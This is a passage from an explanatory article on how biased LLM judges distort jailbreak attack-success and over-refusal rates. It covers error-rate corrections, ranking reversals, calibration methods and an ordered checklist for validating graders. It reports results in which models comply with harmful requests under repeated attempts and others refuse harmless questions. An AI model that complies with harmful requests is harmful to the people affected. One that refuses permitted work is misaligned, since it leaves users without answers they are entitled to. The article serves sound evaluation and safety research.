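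|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Leans towards "refusal" | 99% | 10% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| Leans towards "answer" | 90% | 1% | 18.9% | 3.7% |

With the grader that leans towards "refusal", the measured attack success rate is almost exactly right, but the measured over-refusal rate is four times the true one. This grader mostly errs by labelling answers as refusals, and answers make up 97% of the replies to harmless requests but only 10% of the replies to harmful ones. A grader with the opposite lean nearly doubles the attack success rate and barely changes the over-refusal rate. An evaluator who validates a grader on only harmful or only harmless requests can easily miss its main fault.

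High overall agreement with humans can also hide a judge's bias toward one verdict. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's harm verdicts with human labels on 200 replies and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had passed a reply that humans called unsafe. Half the sample were replies the judge had flagged, so humans found harm in 99 of 100 flagged replies and 13 of 100 passed ones. If the judge flagged 20% of all replies and these proportions held, the true rate of harmful replies would be about 30%.

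Many evaluations allow several attempts at each request and count a success if the judge flags any of the replies. Repeated attempts magnify a judge's bias towards "harmful". With a false-alarm rate of 2% and 50 attempts per request, a model that never complied would have an attack success rate of 64%, assuming independent errors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times without changing the wording. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave an attack success rate of 100%, while a Qwen3 judge with a detailed rubric gave 50%.

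### Over-refusal and hedged answers

A grader's fixed preference about a feature of replies distorts over-refusal rates more for some models than for others, because some models show the feature much more often. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They measured excess refusal, which is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones, using a small Gemma model to label refusals. Three annotators reviewed 500 of the replies it labeled as refusals and found that 136 contained a substantive answer, often after a disclaimer about having no data or personal opinions.

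Zahraei and colleagues then used a rule-based screen, which closely matched the annotators, to relabel such replies throughout the data. Average excess refusal fell only slightly, from 7.3 to 6.2 points. It fell much more for two models that tend to write long, hedged replies, from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Excess refusal in the other 24 models stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a single constant could not have corrected all 26. The annotators reviewed only replies that the judge had labeled as refusals, so any refusals it labeled as answers remain mislabeled.

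Length and technical detail caused a similar problem in *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether models refuse biology research prompts. One judge labelled 58.1% of replies "non-responsive", while two others gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies. Many of the affected replies were long technical answers from Mistral, Amazon and DeepSeek models. Treating them as refusals would have inflated those models' refusal rates but not Anthropic's, because most of Anthropic's refusals came from a content filter and never reached the judge. The main figures exclude the faulty verdicts.

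### When an offset cancels in a comparison

Rankings can survive errors that make the individual rates useless. If a judge has the same true-positive and false-alarm rates on two models' replies, then

reported difference = J × true difference,

where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-alarm rate. With J = 0.6, a true gap of ten points appears as six, but the order of the models stays right. A constant offset therefore cancels in a ranking, though not in the size of the gap, provided that the models' replies are equally hard to judge.

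Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general formula. If the error rates differ between models A and B, then

reported difference = J_A × true difference + δ, with δ = ΔH × π_B + ΔFA × (1 − π_B).

Each difference is B's value minus A's. ΔH and ΔFA are the differences in the judge's true-positive and false-alarm rates, and π_B is B's true rate. The order of the two models reverses if δ has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in absolute value than J_A times that difference. When the models' true rates are close, even a small δ is enough to reverse the order.

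An example from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, shows that equal accuracy does not prevent this. Two models both comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right on 80% of each model's replies. Yet the reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | True rate | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate | J | Reported rate |
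|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 0.60 | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 60% |

The judge discriminates about equally well on both models, but its criterion is more lenient for A. Fiedler's check, which compares J between models, would not detect this problem because J is 0.60 for both. Correcting both models with A's rates would give 50% for A and 73% for B, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. Evaluators therefore need to compare the true-positive and false-alarm rates separately.

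Whether a change of grader reverses a ranking depends on what the evaluation is ranking. Nguyen and colleagues graded eight attack methods on three models with keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier and the Qwen3 judge. Averaging their results over the attack methods gives these success rates for each model:

| Model | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
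| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

All three graders ranked the models in the same order, although the rate for a single model varied between graders by a factor of up to 4.5. The ranking of attack methods was much less stable. One method ranked first under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. Many of the replies to it only restated the request, so they contained no refusal phrase and no help. Across all eight methods, the rankings from keyword matching and the Qwen3 judge had a correlation of about −0.45.

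A constant offset can't explain these reversals, because no grader was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier gave one method a rate of 0%, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 37%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so they could not tell which grader was wrong. The graders may also have been applying different definitions of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) raises the same concern about six widely used evaluators, whose developers designed them around different definitions and tested them under different conditions.

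Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Li measured how often a judge's error rates differ between two versions of an agent, using coding agents, whose work software tests can check. Three judges compared 20 pairs of versions. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the difference in error rates detectably affected the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish. Correcting the new version's results with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In a separate experiment, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because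 it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the reference score. Safety graders may do better or worse than these judges, but a chat model's style of refusal also changes between versions.

Even a judge that treats every model alike can reverse a comparison between two models if it grades some requests less accurately than others. Suppose a new version of a model stops complying with 30 of 1,000 harmful requests and starts complying with 20 others. Its true attack success rate falls by one point. If J (the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate) is 0.4 on the 30 requests and 0.8 on the 20, the judge records on average 12 fewer successes on the first group and 16 more on the second, so the measured rate rises by 0.4 points. This could happen if the developers mainly fixed subtle harms that the judge often missed.

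Tests with simulated random errors don't rule out systematic bias, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) acknowledges. Its test flipped judge labels at random 1,000 times, based on measured disagreement rates, and the average rank correlation with the original ranking stayed between 0.933 and 0.975. Random flips mainly shrink the gaps between models.

### Whether two success rates are comparable at all

Correcting the judge can't make two attack success rates comparable if they measure different things. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

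Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that fails the first condition, with reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the higher figure, an attack counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the lower figure was based on a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B and got a success rate of 83%. The best attack in another study had reached 88% on the same model, although the judges were not identical.

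Even with a judge that detected compliance perfectly, a safety evaluation would overstate the danger if many of its test requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published benchmark. They considered compliance a clear violation of the developer's policy in only one case, borderline in seven and acceptable in two.

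They recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, choose quantities that can support the intended comparison, and check that complying with each request would be harmful. They also want evaluators to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

### The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports error rates for 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, tested with four open models and five attack methods. Human labellers scored the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

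The paper gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in its abstract and 6,442 in its introduction. The larger number is correct, because the researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid labellers did another 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It notes that the number of replies falls from each score to the next, so the harmful replies, which are those scored 3 to 5, can't make up more than 60% of the total.

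The researchers tested Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3 on 2,746 replies, selected to include equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack. Average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing and varied with the model. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Because the set is balanced, these accuracies give J values of −0.10 and 0.16, which are too low for a useful correction with the error-rate formula.

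Null-input and batch calibration would not help either, because all they do to a binary verdict is move the threshold, and JailJudge's scores did little to separate the two classes at any threshold. Its AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attack methods (a d′ of about −0.1 to 0.5), where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers labelled only replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so a judge's accuracy over a whole evaluation can be much higher than these results show. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies are obvious refusals that a judge marks correctly, and its accuracy on the other 200 is 55%. The judge then agrees with humans on 91% of all replies, even though it is close to guessing on the ones that determine the attack success rate.

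The selection also means that the study could not measure missed harm. Nobody labelled the harmful replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the data can't provide a true-positive rate for the full set of replies. The paper's correction multiplies each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. In one comparison, this moved the attack method with the highest reported rate to last place. Because the correction ignores missed harm, it can only lower a rate, and the new order could be wrong if the judge misses more harm from some methods than from others.

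The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success. At StrongREJECT's overall precision of 22%, ten flagged replies would include at least one harmful reply 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since judges were much less accurate on some requests than on others. For several requests, the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

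### How published evaluations check their graders

Official guidance supports validating judges but leaves most of the method to the evaluator. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint network of ten governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* as guidance for outside evaluators. It calls for checking judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and for checking the grader's bias and calibration. It also suggests using multiple judges and prediction-powered inference to improve reliability. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming and refusal testing.

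The same guidance recommends using one set of graders and rubrics for every model, so that a comparison reflects differences in the outputs and not in the judging. This is necessary but not enough, since a single judge produced both the 46% and the 60% in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. In the notice for its own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

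The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart give a more detailed example in a joint paper, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). A researcher labelled a quarter of the dataset by hand and compared the labels with Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on whether replies were refusals, which gave an F1 score of 0.998. Reading the disagreements also showed that some models had abandoned tasks they considered unsolvable, which a binary refusal label doesn't describe well.

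A safety grader's measured agreement with humans depends heavily on how evaluators treat replies that the human labellers disagree about. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three researchers labelled replies to XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look unsafe. On replies where the researchers agreed, WildGuard's refusal verdicts matched their label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. On all replies, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. An over-refusal rate also covers the disputed replies, so the 89.5% figure is more relevant.

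A judge may agree with human reviewers more closely on one question than on another. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge agreed closely with two human reviewers on whether a model had refused, with Cohen's kappa of 0.891 and 0.933 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On whether the reply was harmful, kappa was only 0.557 and 0.495, because the judge found harm too often. Whenever the judge found no harm, the reviewers' consensus was also that there was none. Its refusal rates could therefore be accurate even though its harm rates were too high.

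Panels of judges are a weaker check than human labels. The seven safety judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) agreed weakly on the same replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23. The researchers took a majority vote to average out the judges' individual biases. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different companies on RewardBench. Much of these judges' agreement may therefore reflect shared mistakes.

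*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the error-rate formula to results from a GPT-5.4 judge, which decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a true-positive rate of 87.1% and a true-negative rate of 96.8%. The correction changed a raw rate of about 20% by less than one percentage point but had a larger effect on rates of 5% to 8%.

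The change at 20% is small partly because missed cases and false alarms happen to cancel at that rate. The formula would reduce a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% and increase one of 50% to 55.8%. If a safety grader had the same error rates, the uncorrected attack success rate would be more than 4% when the true rate was 2%.

### The corrections compared

| Correction | Needs | Removes | Assumes | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Ranking of models |
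|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-input calibration | Label probabilities | Constant offset | The null input is neutral | Often too high, because a blank reply is safe | Too low if the judge reads a blank as a refusal | Order often survives, but gaps change |
| Batch calibration | Label probabilities and a batch of replies | Constant offset and average evidence | A balanced batch | Moves towards 50% | Moves towards 50% | Unreliable if each model is its own batch |
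| Reordering | Extra calls | Position preference | Only the order has changed | Little change, unless the order of labels in the rubric matters | Same as for attack success | Matters most for close pairwise comparisons |
| Length control | Verdicts and reply lengths | Whatever varies with length | Extra length is not extra harm | Too low if detail makes replies harmful | Unreliable, because refusals are short | Can favour models that give detailed harmful help |
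| Rubric change | A judge that accepts instructions, and labels to test it | Some effects of tone, style and label | The judge follows the rubric | Can move either way | Can separate hedged answers from refusals | Changes most if the models differ in style |
| Label-based correction | Human labels for each model | Average error from any cause | Correct labels from a comparable sample | Right on average, with a wider interval | Right on average, with a wider interval | Shared error rates can reverse it |

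Batch calibration is especially risky when the results are used to rank models. Suppose the example guard used earlier, with no preference and a d′ of 2, is calibrated separately on four models that comply with 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% of harmful requests. The measured attack success rates are then 49.7%, 47.5%, 50.0% and 52.5%. The correction removes nearly all the differences between the models and makes the safest one look worse than the second safest. Pooling all the models' replies into one batch avoids this, because every model then gets the same threshold.

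Changing the rubric is the only correction in the table that can improve how well a judge distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. RAND compared five grading methods with expert grades on four benchmarks, including HarmBench. A single rubric reduced error most consistently, and more elaborate methods, such as splitting the criteria or optimising the prompt automatically, did not do better. Changing the rubric can also change what counts as success, so an evaluator has to regrade every model with the new rubric before comparing them.

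### One set of 1,000 replies, two corrections

Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, so its true attack success rate is 10%. The grader has a d′ of 2 and a slight offset towards "safe" (b = −1 in log-odds). For a blank reply, its log-odds of "unsafe" are −3, which is a 95% probability of "safe". The offset accounts for −1 of that, and the other −2 is there because a blank reply really is harmless.

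Null-input calibration adds 3 to every reply's log-odds. Label-based correction adjusts the total using the grader's true-positive and false-alarm rates (here 69.1% and 6.7%).

| Method | Harmful replies flagged (of 100) | Harmless replies flagged (of 900) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69 | 60 | 12.9% |
| Null-input calibration | 98 | 450 | 54.8% |
| Removing only the offset | 84 | 143 | 22.7% |
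| Label-based correction | 69 | 60 | 10.0% |

The two corrections move the reported rate in opposite directions. Null-input calibration overcorrects because it treats a correct verdict on the blank input as bias. But even removing exactly the offset, as in the third row, would raise the reported rate from 12.9% to 22.7%, further from the truth. The lean towards "safe" had been suppressing false alarms, which affect the rate more than missed harm does when only a tenth of the replies are harmful. Removing a fixed preference makes the judge neutral between the two verdicts, but does not necessarily make its count accurate.

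The label-based figure is right on average but imprecise. With 100 labelled replies of each kind, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%, which rules out 54.8% but not the uncorrected 12.9%.

An evaluator with only the two conflicting figures could find out which one to trust by having humans label a small random sample of the changed verdicts. Null-input calibration changed 419 verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe", but only 29 of those replies are harmful. A sample of 50 would therefore contain about three harmful replies, which would show that the new threshold is much too low.

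Applying both corrections can be worse than applying either one alone. If the evaluator calibrates with the blank and then uses error rates measured before calibration, the formula turns 54.8% into 77%. It would return 10% if the error rates were measured again at the new threshold.

The choice matters less for ranking in this example. If a second model complies with 20% of requests and its replies are equally hard to judge, the uncorrected grader reports 12.9% for the first model and 19.2% for the second, while the calibrated grader reports 54.8% and 59.5%. Both graders rank the models correctly, but the ten-point gap shrinks to about six points with the uncorrected grader and five with the calibrated one.

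### An order of checks

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by working through the checks in this order, since the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. Define a harmful reply, a refusal and a successful attack before grading. Give every model and attack method the same number of attempts, and remove requests that a model could safely answer.
2. Run part of the evaluation twice with the same prompt to measure random changes. Count the judge's own refusals and unreadable verdicts separately. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a task and another declined none of them. If many verdicts are missing, calculate the result once with all of them as harmful and once with all of them as harmless.
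3. Score a dummy judge that gives every reply the same verdict. If it agrees with humans nearly as often as the real judge does, overall agreement is the wrong measure.
4. Change one surface feature at a time, such as order, length, an apology or the label names, and compare the changes in verdict with those from the repeated runs. Fix what a clearer rubric or a second order can fix.
5. Freeze the judge, rubric and threshold, then have people label a random sample of each model's replies without seeing the verdicts. Include replies that the judge passed as well as ones it flagged. If one group makes up a larger share of the sample than of the full set, reweight the results.
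6. Calculate the true-positive and false-alarm rates for each model. If J is low, improve or replace the judge, or rely mainly on the human labels. Share error rates between models only if both rates are similar and the labelled samples are large enough to show it.
7. Correct each model's total with its own error rates. For two versions of the same model, label both versions' replies to the same requests and estimate the difference directly. The judge may add little at this point: with 80 labelled tasks, Li found that it narrowed the interval for such a difference by only 5%.
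8. Publish the raw and corrected rates with their intervals, the error rates for each model, the number of attempts per request and the treatment of contested replies.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 7 after any change to the judge, its prompt or its serving software. For a new model under test, label a fresh sample of its replies even if the judge has not changed.
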